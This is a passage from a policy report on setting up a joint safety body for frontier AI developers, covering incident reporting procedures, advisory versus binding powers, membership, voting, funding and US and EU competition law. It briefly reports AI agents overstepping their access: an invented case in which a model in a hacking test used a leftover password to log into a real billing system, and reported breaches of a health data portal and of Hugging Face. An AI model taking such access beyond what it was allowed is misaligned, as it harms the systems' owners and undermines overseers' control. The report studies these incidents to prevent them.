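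Neither law gives developers the legal protection they would most want in return for sharing. SB 813 does not shield companies from lawsuits. It makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a case about harm from AI. Neither law stops a court from demanding the incident reports that a company gives to a joint body.

SB 813 may still help. It requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could agree on common definitions of incidents, which a joint body could use. The law also lets organisations redact their annual reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A joint body could copy that rule into its contract. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects further audit rules to follow, so founders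 should check whether later laws offer more help.

### How advice can gain weight without force

The National Transportation Safety Board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. But federal law gives the transportation secretary 90 days to answer each one in writing and to explain any refusal. The board publishes the answers and rates them as acceptable or unacceptable, so any refusal is public.

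An AI body could put similar duties in its membership contract. It would publish its reports by default, and a member who wanted one kept secret would have to argue for it. Members would have to reply by a deadline, and a public register would show what each had promised and later done. Anyone who disagreed with a report could attach a signed minority opinion, so the majority would not have to weaken its advice to get everyone to agree.

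Publicity could also make members less willing to report failures. The body can reduce this problem by addressing each recommendation to every member it might concern. The register would then show which companies adopted the advice, but not whose incidents had prompted it.

### A sample procedure

The contract would require a member to send a report within seven days of confirming a serious incident or near miss. Day 0 is the day that report arrives.

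1. By day 2, the staff warn other members that may have the same fault, without naming the member that reported it.
2. By day 14, the director decides whether to open a full inquiry.
3. By day 60, the staff send members a draft. Members have ten days to correct facts and mark confidential details, but cannot veto conclusions.
4. By day 75, a panel of members' engineers and outside experts adopts the report, labels each recommendation "serious" or "routine", and attaches any minority opinions.
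5. By day 105, every member replies that it will adopt each recommendation, adopt it in part or reject it, with reasons and a completion date.
6. By day 120, the body publishes the report and the replies. If publication would expose an unfixed weakness, an outside reviewer can delay the sensitive parts by up to 90 days.
7. By day 300, the staff check what members have done and update the register.

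In an invented case, four developers called Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood belong to a joint body. On 1 March, Birch reports that a model in a hacking test found a working password left over from an earlier run and used it to log in to Birch's real billing system. On 3 March, the body's staff warn the other three. Cedar searches 80,000 runs and finds two similar cases, while Alder finds none in 50,000 and Dogwood finds none in 20,000.

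The director opens an inquiry on 15 March. The draft of 30 April recommends that every test password expire when its run ends. Cedar corrects a date and asks the staff to drop the recommendation, but they decline. On 15 May the panel adopts the report and labels the recommendation "serious". An engineer from Cedar attaches a minority opinion arguing that weekly expiry would remove most of the risk at much less cost. The members reply by 14 June, the body publishes on 29 June, and the staff finish their checks on 26 December.

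| Developer | Reply in June | Register in December |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Adopts, by 1 August | Closed: staff tried 50 old passwords and none worked |
| Birch | Adopts immediately | Closed: staff confirmed the change |
| Cedar | Adopts in part: passwords will expire weekly | Open: weekly expiry works, but old passwords last up to seven days |
| Dogwood | Rejects: its tests use no passwords | Closed: staff confirmed the reason |

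Dogwood was right to reject the advice, so simply counting adoptions would be a misleading way to judge it. Cedar is harder to assess from outside. If it had another near miss in October, the staff would know, but the public register would show the recommendation only as open. Readers could see that Cedar had not done everything the panel asked, but they could not tell how much that mattered.

### Advisory or binding powers

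Supporters of an advisory body argue that rival developers will disclose more to a body that cannot punish them, as pilots did when they reported safety problems to NASA. Critics reply that pilots went to NASA because they wanted to avoid a regulator, and that most AI developers have no such regulator.

Australia's experience supports the critics. An OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November, ministers announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies, including for failing to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted the recommendations of a separate review, which suggested considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their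 models from causing harm.

Supporters can answer that a company facing prosecution would have lawyers check every sentence it disclosed. The same review recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement did not address limits on how officials could use what companies report. The law firm also notes that the government had not published draft legislation or a start date.

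That delay illustrates the supporters' other main argument, that developers can sign a contract while legislators are still defining a frontier model. Karnofsky adds that regulating poorly understood risks too early could produce bad rules. Critics respond that quick advice may have little effect when following it is expensive.

The National Transportation Safety Board's record supports them on this point. In 1970, after a head-on train collision in Connecticut, the board began recommending systems that automatically stop a train if the driver misses a signal. Railways objected to the cost. Congress did not require the systems until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them only in 2020. Shared evidence did not stop the halibut fleet from overfishing either.

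Supporters can fairly reply that Congress acted on a case the board had spent decades building. Still, an advisory body may give politicians an excuse to wait, as the first Great Lakes inquiry did, and the White House has already put off further steps until developers agree on standards. Even some critics of the industry see a use for temporary arrangements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

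The arguments about candour are mainly arguments against punishing companies for what they reveal, and are much weaker against punishing them for revealing nothing. A good arrangement would therefore combine a binding duty to report, protection for what members report, and advice that members may decline. The body's founders can put the duty in a contract, but only governments can limit how officials and courts use the reports. The founders should also state in the mandate that the body's work is no reason to postpone legislation.

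### A clause for advice that members keep ignoring

Founders could also agree in advance to review the body's powers if advice fails. The decision to hold that review should not depend on the overall adoption rate, because members could adopt ten of eleven recommendations (91%) that are easy to follow and reject the one that would prevent a disaster.

A better trigger would count only recommendations that the panel labelled "serious" before members replied. For example, a review could begin if one member left two of them open for a year, or if three stayed open across the whole membership. A rejection whose reasons the staff had confirmed, like Dogwood's, would not count. Once a review began, an outside reviewer would have 90 days to publish a report on whether the members should face contractual penalties, whether the body should expel those that persist, or whether a legislature should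 act.

The clause has weaknesses. The panel might label fewer recommendations "serious" to avoid a confrontation. Members might report less if they expected the body to gain power over them. Any new penalties should therefore apply only to later recommendations, and the body should never use earlier reports as evidence. A member could also leave before the review finished. If new powers required everyone's consent, the member that had ignored the advice could block them, just as it could block an inquiry.

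For that reason, the clause should guarantee a public review rather than promise new powers. The members would have about 15 months from the first missed deadline to answer a question that the halibut commission took five years to raise and the two governments took seven to settle. The reviewer should also send the report to legislators, who can act on it without the members' consent.

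## Deciding who may join, who votes and who pays

A voluntary body mostly learns about accidents at the companies that join it, and its voting rules determine whether it can act on what it learns. Three US states already define frontier developers in law, which gives the founders some thresholds to start from.

### Eligibility tests

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Illinois uses the same threshold in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. SB 315 puts heavier duties on frontier developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the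 previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls these thresholds "materially identical" to those in California and New York.

| Test | Would probably admit | Would leave out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Developers that train capable models cheaply | Companies rarely publish the figure |
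| Measured capability | Anyone whose model passes a set level of dangerous ability | Developers of large but weak models | Someone must test the model first |
| Revenue above $500 million | OpenAI, Anthropic and large groups such as Google and Meta | Rich laboratories with few sales, such as Safe Superintelligence in 2025 | It measures ability to pay, not danger |
| Willingness to contribute data | Any company that signs the contract | Meta, judging by its chief executive's statements | Companies with the most to hide can stay away |

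Outsiders can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token (word fragment) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies roughly 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, about a thirtieth of the legal threshold. Yet the model competed with American models that had probably cost far more to train.

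More developers will also cross the compute threshold over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One company may train several of these models, but a joint body that grows from five members to twenty may still need different voting rules.

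A capability test comes closest to measuring danger. 李 reports that SAFA would write benchmarks to decide which models need assessment. The founders could be tempted to choose benchmarks that suit their own models. A developer that wanted to stay out could test its model without much effort and report a low score.

Revenue is a better guide to who can afford the work, and the states mostly use it that way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and help pay for the office that runs the scheme, and only they can be fined for failing to report. A joint body that mainly wants incident reports has little reason to exclude developers with low revenue.

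Meta may be unwilling to join a voluntary body. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that competition and legal liability already give developers reason to build safely, according to TechCentral's *Meta to the AI industry* (2026). However, Meta has accepted other outside checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Meta was among the signatories of the White House accord that met US officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. If Meta objects mainly to coordinating with rivals, it might be more willing to give records to an independent custodian than to a body its rivals run.

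The founders could admit any developer that passes either the compute test or the capability test, and let it stay a member as long as it contributes data. Its revenue would affect only its dues.

### Developers of openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces) so anyone can download and run the models. SAFA's first evaluations were not expected to cover many of these developers, though 李 adds that SAFA's standards could later apply to any of their models that proved capable enough.

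The main reason to admit open-model developers is that they cannot recall a model once they release it. A closed developer that learns of a way around its safeguards after release can make changes on its own servers, but an open developer needs the warning before release. Leaving open-model developers out could also help incumbents. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry. AI Central, an opinion blog, similarly complains that the White House accord's signatories already have the safety teams and board committees it calls for, while open-model developers would have to build them. Excluding rivals may also create antitrust risk.

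An open developer has less to offer after release, because it gets no logs from people who run the model on their own computers and cannot repair their copies. Outsiders can also test an open model without the developer's help, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But a joint body would still need the records of the developer's own tests. It should therefore admit open developers on the same terms as closed ones and ask for their data before release. Mistral, a French company that releases many of its models openly, has already signed the Paris call. The call would put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

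### Chinese developers

Chinese companies make some of the most capable open models, and people in many countries run them. American developers could learn as much from a test accident at one of these companies as from one at home. Crowell & Moring note that the state laws cover any developer whose models are available in California, New York or Illinois. In theory, a Chinese developer might therefore have to send incident reports to New York.

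The objections to full membership for Chinese developers are serious. American developers already use the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese rivals copying their models, and full run records would make copying easier. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese member could hardly promise to keep the pool's records from its government. US export controls might also limit what American members could send. Chinese developers would also worry about a body with a US government observer.

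Full membership for Chinese developers looks unrealistic at the start. The body could still accept incident reports from them and send them urgent warnings that do not include a working attack. If companies will not deal with one another directly, governments could pass the messages on, perhaps through a pilot like the one Singapore's prime minister suggested.

### Small firms and testing contractors

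California's legislators recognised that their compute threshold could miss some dangerous models. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Small firms also have fewer staff to find faults without outside help. However, they would contribute few records and might store other companies' records badly. They could instead report incidents and receive warnings and guidance without seeing anyone's raw data.

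A testing contractor such as Irregular may know more about a shared fault than any of its customers. But a contractor with a vote would be judging its own work alongside the customers who pay for it. An earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses a similar conflict for auditors. It bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the audit's results.

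Members can get contractors' evidence without admitting them to the joint body. Each member's testing contracts could require the contractor to report faults to the joint body and answer its staff's questions. Such a requirement would have entitled the staff to the total number of incidents, which Irregular never published.

### Who supplies data and who decides

| Role | Supplies | Receives | Votes |
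|---|---|---|---|
| Full member (frontier developer) | Every incident in scope, and run records for inquiries | Warnings, draft reports, private comparisons | One, except on its own case |
| Associate (small firm) | Incident reports | Warnings and guidance | None |
| Testing contractor | Fault reports and records of test settings | Warnings | None |
| Independent member | Nothing | The evidence for each inquiry | One |
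| Government observer | Nothing | Draft and final reports | None |

The founders could fill the voting seats in three ways. The first is to appoint company delegates, who understand the systems and, like the officials on the Great Lakes board, can get their employers to act if they are senior enough. But a delegate risks her career if she criticises her own company, and may be helping it if she criticises a rival.

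Independent commissioners would serve in a personal capacity and promise to act impartially, as members of the International Joint Commission do. An AI body could appoint academics and retired engineers. It should give each a single fixed term, so that nobody has to please the developers to be reappointed.

The third choice is a mixed board on which outsiders outnumber the industry. The by-laws of FINRA, SAFA's model, require more public governors than industry governors. Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. 李 lists the investor David Friedberg among the people under discussion for SAFA's leadership, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, among the candidates for scientific adviser. An investor would have to disclose any stakes in AI companies, and Barnes would have to stand aside from inquiries that relied on METR's work.

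A board with an outside majority seems best for making decisions, provided company engineers sit on it or advise it. Outsiders who cannot follow the technical evidence will tend to defer to whoever explains it.

### Counting the votes

Suppose the panel that adopts reports has one delegate from each of the four invented developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. It also has three independent members and a government observer who may speak but not vote. The panel must decide whether to adopt a report that criticises Birch. The three independents support adoption, and Birch's delegate opposes it.

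| Rule | Votes needed | If the other three developers also oppose it | If one of them supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 7 of 7 | Fails | Fails, because Birch can block it |
| Simple majority | 4 of 7 | Fails, 3–4 | Passes, 4–3 |
| Simple majority with Birch barred | 4 of 6 | Fails, 3–3 | Passes, 4–2 |

Barring Birch makes little difference to this vote, because the report needs four votes either way and the independents still have to win over one of Birch's rivals. The bar matters more when the panel votes on something that would help Birch, such as rejecting the report or ending the inquiry. If everyone may vote, the four developers can pass such a motion 4–3, but if Birch is barred, the other three can only tie. With Birch barred, its rivals also need at least one independent's vote to adopt a harsh report.

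If the independents' chair could break ties, the independents could adopt the report without any developer's support. If the government observer had a vote and agreed with them, the report would pass 4–3 with Birch barred but tie 4–4 if Birch could vote. Adding two more independents would be simpler, because the independents would then have five votes to the developers' four even when every developer took part.

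Independent members also keep the panel working when several developers share a fault. If two developers must stand aside, five votes remain, and the three independent members can decide on their own. If all four developers are affected, as in Irregular's case, the independent members could still adopt a report.

### Reciprocity and free riding

Under a reciprocity rule, a company that contributes no data gets no access to anyone else's. British lenders, who compete for the same borrowers, share credit records in roughly this way. A lender that supplies only its customers' defaults sees only other lenders' defaults, and it must supply its customers' fuller payment histories to see those held by other lenders.

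The reciprocity rule gives each developer a reason to share its records. Suppose that each of four developers loses 3 units by sharing, in lawyers' time and embarrassment, and that each of the others gains 2. If all four share, each gains 3 × 2 − 3 = 3. Without the rule, a developer gains 6 if it withholds its own records but reads those of the other three, so each has a reason to withhold. If they all do, nobody gains anything. Under the rule, a developer that withholds gets nothing, but it gains 3 if it shares along with the others.

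Published reports weaken the rule, because anyone can read them. If publication gives outsiders a share *s* of the benefit, a developer gains more by joining only when

(1 − *s*) × (number of developers − 1) × benefit > cost

With the figures above, *s* must stay below one half. The body can publish its main findings and still attract members if it gives them enough that outsiders do not get, such as early drafts and private comparisons. It should send urgent warnings to everyone at risk, including companies outside the body, because the people a faulty model could hurt did not choose whether its developer joined.

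The staff should judge a contribution by its completeness. They can check how many runs a member searched and whether it sent every incident that met the definition. Judging it by the number of incidents would penalise a careful developer for having few and encourage others to pad their reports with trivial ones.

### Joining late, expulsion and leaving

A developer might wait to join until the pool of testing data becomes valuable. To discourage this, the contract could give a new member access to the previous year's records only after it hands over its own records for that year. A large entry fee would also discourage waiting, but it would keep out poorer rivals. The independent members should decide whether an applicant meets the published criteria, so that existing members cannot veto a competitor.

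Withholding data or using it commercially should be grounds for expulsion, but rejecting one recommendation should not, since members are free to decline advice. Expulsion would deprive the pool of the member's future records, so the body should first suspend the member's access but still require the member to report. Expelling Birch might then require five of the other six votes, so neither its three rivals nor the three independents could do it alone.

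The founders must also decide what happens to a departing member's data. A company that can withdraw all its data at once can leave just before an inquiry and take the evidence with it, but cautious developers may never join if the body keeps everything forever. A reasonable compromise would require six months' notice and let the staff keep the records needed for open inquiries until those finish. The staff would delete the other raw records within a year, but keep published findings and the anonymous lessons behind them.

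### Who pays

| Source of money | Main advantage | Pressure funders can exert |
|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | Nobody buys extra influence | Any member can threaten to withdraw its share |
| Revenue-based dues | Small developers can afford to join | The largest member can threaten to take most of the budget away |
| Government money | The body can start before developers agree on dues | Officials can cut the money or attach conditions |
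| Endowment | No yearly bargaining | Donors have little after the gift, though they may choose the first trustees |

Suppose the body costs $20 million a year and its four member developers have annual revenues of $100 billion, $40 billion, $9.5 billion and $0.5 billion. Equal dues would be $5 million each, or 1% of the smallest developer's revenue. If dues were proportional to revenue, the smallest would pay about $67,000 and the largest $13.3 million, two-thirds of the budget. Capping each member's share at 40% would make the payments $8 million, $8 million, $3.8 million and $0.2 million. The cap would reduce the largest developer's leverage while still letting the smallest afford to join.

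Two states already plan to charge large frontier developers for supervision. New York will divide its office's costs among them in pro rata shares, and the Illinois bill would also have developers cover past deficits. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither provision specifies what the shares are proportional to, which a joint body should do in its contract. Under Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, and one that does not pay its share can owe penalties on top of the debt. A voluntary body, by contrast, could do little more than suspend a member that stopped paying.

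The government funded the carmakers' partnership, and government funding would also suit a trial period. Mixing sources can protect a body from any one funder's influence. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has since 1980 received about half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle and engine makers. Industry groups had disputed two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute reanalysed both in 2000 and largely confirmed their findings. This is only one case, but it shows that a body can take an industry's money and still publish findings the industry dislikes.

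An endowment would offer the most independence, but it would take $500 million to fund a $20 million annual budget if the trustees spent 4% a year. They should not invest that money in members' shares, because a report that damaged a member could then reduce the body's income. Without an endowment, members could commit their dues for three years at a time and agree, as the Illinois bill requires for audits, that no payment depends on what the body finds.

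## Keeping the exchange within competition law

A joint body would bring rivals together to exchange information, which competition law sometimes forbids. US law gives developers a good deal of freedom to pool safety data, much less to share plans for future models, and very little to agree on how fast to build them.

### Why an exchange among rivals can be unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They apply two standards, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Some conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, is illegal per se, which means a court condemns it without considering the reasons for it. Courts judge most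 other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

In a rule-of-reason case, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved that benefit with less harm to competition.

Courts usually judge a bare exchange of information under the rule of reason. Such an exchange can harm customers even if the companies never agree on anything. Suppose two of the invented developers, Alder and Birch, are each hurrying to release a model by June because each fears the other will be first. Birch then circulates test results showing that its model can't be ready before October. Alder can now delay its release, spend less on the new model and keep charging full price for the old one.

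The Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions about two such exchanges in the 1920s. In 1921 it ruled against an association of hardwood producers whose members reported their sales, prices and buyers every day. The association's analyst circulated the figures with warnings against producing too much. The association was a kind of advisory body, since no mill had to follow the analyst's advice. In 1925 the court allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and details of past sales, in statistics that named no member and that buyers could also see.

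Later courts have looked at similar features. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), where oil companies allegedly exchanged salary data, a federal appeals court considered how few firms competed, how recent and specific the data was, and whether the public could see it. Few firms develop frontier AI, which counts against an exchange between them, so the body has to be more careful about the data.

Customers who win a section 1 case can collect three times their losses. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, though it normally reserves them for plain cartels.

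A safety motive does not excuse a restraint on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act's policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Developers could therefore defend a data pool by arguing that it helps each of them sell a safer product, but they could not defend a limit on competition by arguing that competition in AI is itself dangerous.

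### Why a third party is not a defence

Rivals may not share information through a go-between if they may not share it directly. Recent cases about pricing software show how courts approach indirect sharing. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a proposed class action against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had used the same software to help set room rates. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court relied on allegations that the hotels gave the software current, private data on prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed its recommendations.

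Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit about Las Vegas hotels in August 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reconciles the two rulings by distinguishing software that pools competitors' private information from software that works on each client's data separately. The law firm argues that the claim survives if the information is pooled, and that no antitrust theory applies if it is kept separate. The Justice Department drew a similar distinction on 4 September, when it proposed a settlement that would stop the property manager Pinnacle from using pricing software that relies on other landlords' sensitive data.

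A custodian for AI testing data would pool private information from rivals who know that the others contribute, and the joint body would then recommend what they should do. The important difference from the casino case is that the hotels' software recommended prices, while a recommendation that test passwords should expire leaves every developer free to compete on price, quality and speed. A custodian reduces the competition-law risk only if it does not reveal one member's sensitive information to the others, in its reports or in conversation.

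A body can also be liable under competition law even if its advice is not binding. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the society published safety codes for boilers that were advisory in themselves. Volunteers with ties to a leading maker of boiler safety devices arranged for the society to send out a letter suggesting that a new rival's device was unsafe. The maker's sales staff then showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it was a non-profit and had gained nothing. An AI body could likewise be liable if its staff let an engineer from Alder draft a warning about Dogwood's model.

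### Sorting testing data by risk

According to an analysis on Mondaq, sharing information about threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques is relatively safe under competition law, while discussing capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation is riskier. The table applies that division to the kinds of testing data a joint body might collect. The ratings are rough because courts look at the details of each exchange.

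| Data | Antitrust risk | Why | A safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and safeguard failures | Low | They help each developer repair its own product | Describe the flaw and the repair, not the effect on sales |
| Incidents and near misses | Low | They concern past events | Leave out the names and launch plans of unreleased models |
| Test questions and methods | Low to moderate | Common tests can improve products, but members could choose tests that suit themselves | Let each developer decide whether to use them |
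| Scores for released models | Moderate | Rivals can measure much of this themselves | Wait until the model is on sale |
| Full run records | Moderate to high | They mix safety facts with details of product design | Let only the custodian's staff read them |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | High | They show how strong the next product is, and perhaps how near | Keep them from members, apart from what an urgent warning requires |
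| Release dates, training plans and computing budgets | High | Rivals could slow down or speed up to match | Do not collect them |

Safety reports can include commercially sensitive details. For example, a developer might write in an incident report that "the model we plan to ship in March" found an unknown flaw in a web browser. Other developers need to know about the flaw, and perhaps that a model can now find such flaws, but they do not need the release date, so the staff should remove it before sending the warning.

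Some high-risk data is also very useful for safety, such as signs that several members' unreleased models attack forbidden targets. The staff could compare those results and warn each member about its own model without revealing how competitors' models performed. Collecting such data is harder to justify if members only want to know who is ahead.

Lawfare also notes that deeper collaboration, such as access to unreleased models and unpublished safety research, may bring more legal uncertainty than routine exchanges, which is a further reason to begin with incidents.

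### Sharing test data is different from agreeing to slow down

An agreement to pause development raises a separate and much more serious problem, because courts commonly treat an agreement among rivals to limit output as illegal per se, and a new model is a kind of output. A Lawfare article on pauses points out that a credible pause needs clear rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but that more precise rules make the pause look more like an agreement about when competitors will bring products to market.

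Car makers have twice faced competition cases over joint work on pollution controls. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American manufacturers and their trade association over a programme in which they shared research and patents. The department alleged that the companies had also delayed pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing and installing them. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid.

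Each AI developer may slow its own work for safety reasons, even after reading the joint body's report, but it takes a legal risk if it makes that decision conditional on what its rivals do. The body can properly recommend that test environments have no route to the internet, but not that members hold back their next models until October. Advice that no member should release a model until it passes a certain test falls between the two, because it would affect every member's timing. The staff would do better to describe only the safety problem and how to fix it.

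Developers who think everyone should slow down can still jointly ask the government to require a slowdown. US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a rule that would restrict competition. It does not protect developers who put the rule into effect themselves while they wait.

### What protection each legal route gives

| Route | What it gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
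| The 2014 federal statement on cyber threats | An explanation of how the two federal agencies judge technical sharing | Suits by states and customers, and subjects other than cyber threats |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intention on one described plan | Later changes of mind, the Federal Trade Commission, states and customers |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment and, after notification, single damages | Liability for an unreasonable restraint, and conduct outside the venture |
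| Statutory exemption | A defence against any antitrust claim that the statute covers | Everything outside its wording |

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical facts such as a malicious program's signature reveal little about prices, costs or business plans. By that reasoning, a joint body could circulate a warning about an open internet connection or a new jailbreak. But the statement does not change the law. According to Mondaq's analysis, agency guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion, though it can persuade courts in private and state cases.

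Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures. The exemption would probably cover the software flaw that OpenAI's models used to reach Hugging Face, but probably not a finding that a model helps people design a pathogen. The law was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, so a developer should check that it is in force before relying on it.

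A business review letter fits the joint body more closely, because in it the Justice Department responds to one particular plan. Before putting the plan into effect, the founders would have to describe it in full, including the members, the data, who sees the data and what the reports contain. The department can reply that it does not presently intend to challenge the plan, that it might, or that it declines to say. It publishes its answer and normally the request too. It keeps the right to sue later, although it has said it has never brought a criminal case against a company that disclosed everything when it requested review. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

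These letters usually take months. During the Covid-19 pandemic, both agencies promised to answer urgent health and safety requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise for AI without a new law.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research ventures, including those that collect, exchange and analyse research information. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason. A venture also limits the damages it can owe if it notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of its written agreement. If customers proved a loss of $100 million, the members would owe $100 million plus interest and legal fees, instead of the $300 million plus fees they would owe under ordinary antitrust law. The body would have to file again when its membership changed.

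Holland & Knight warns that the act gives only partial protection to an agreement on pacing. It excludes exchanges of prices, costs and marketing information that the venture does not reasonably need. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a slowdown would. For a body that only analyses test failures, filing a notice under the act seems worthwhile because it is fairly inexpensive. A standards organisation can also limit its damages under the act, but that protection does not extend to participating companies, so SAFA's founders should not assume that its status would protect them.

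A statutory exemption gives the most protection because courts must apply it, including in suits brought by private plaintiffs. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already offers similar protection. It gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. Officials must attend the meetings, and the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Before AI developers could use section 708, the president would have to find a threat to national defence, which may be easier to argue for attacks on networks than for ordinary test failures.

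### The former federal safety zone

For nearly thirty years, US companies had a set of numbers to follow. The Justice Department and the FTC put them in a policy statement on health care in 1993 and kept them when they revised it in 1996. The agencies said that, apart from extraordinary cases, they would not challenge hospitals and doctors for exchanging prices and wages through a survey if:

- a third party, such as a consultant or trade association, managed it
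- the data was more than three months old
- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic
- no provider supplied more than 25% of any statistic, by weight
- nobody could work out a particular provider's figures from the results.

If five hospitals in a survey of nurses' pay each employ 100 nurses, each hospital has 20% of the weight in the average, and the survey qualifies. If one employs 200 and the others 100 each, the largest has 200 ÷ 600, or 33%, and the survey does not qualify, even though it has enough contributors.

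Companies in many other industries adopted the same limits. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Justice Department officials argued that the numbers had become too permissive, because software could now draw useful conclusions from old or aggregated data and a third party could make coordination easier.

The withdrawal removed the agencies' assurance that they would leave such exchanges alone, but it did not make the exchanges illegal. Lawyers now have to assess each exchange as a whole, though many probably still use the old numbers as a starting point. A pool of four developers would have fallen short of the five-contributor minimum even before the withdrawal.

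The numerical limits on age and aggregation also suit statistics better than warnings. A three-month delay makes sense for wage data, but it would defeat the purpose of a warning about a faulty test environment. The body should therefore apply those limits to the comparisons it publishes and justify urgent warnings by their technical content.

The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, issued in 2000, included a safety zone for joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary on AI cooperation, reports that the agencies also withdrew these guidelines, in December 2024, and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, proposed a safe harbour for research collaborations with up to 25% of the market. The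 agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### European rules

Developers that sell in the EU must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Exchanging information that makes rivals' behaviour more predictable can be enough to count as a concerted practice. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting can be enough.

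EU law separates restrictions of competition "by object", which are harmful by nature, from those "by effect", whose consequences the authority must examine. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines list exchanges that it may treat as restrictions by object, including those about future prices, production and product features that matter to customers. Telling rivals what an unreleased model can do could fall into this group. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data becomes harmless.

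A company that receives sensitive information can be liable too. If it stays active in the market, EU courts presume that it used the information unless it shows otherwise. It should therefore object openly and at once, or report the exchange to the authorities.

The custodian also risks liability. In 2015 the same court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and handled sales data for chemical cartels, although it sold no chemicals. Mayer Brown reports that Britain's competition authority opened an investigation in February 2026 into hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider.

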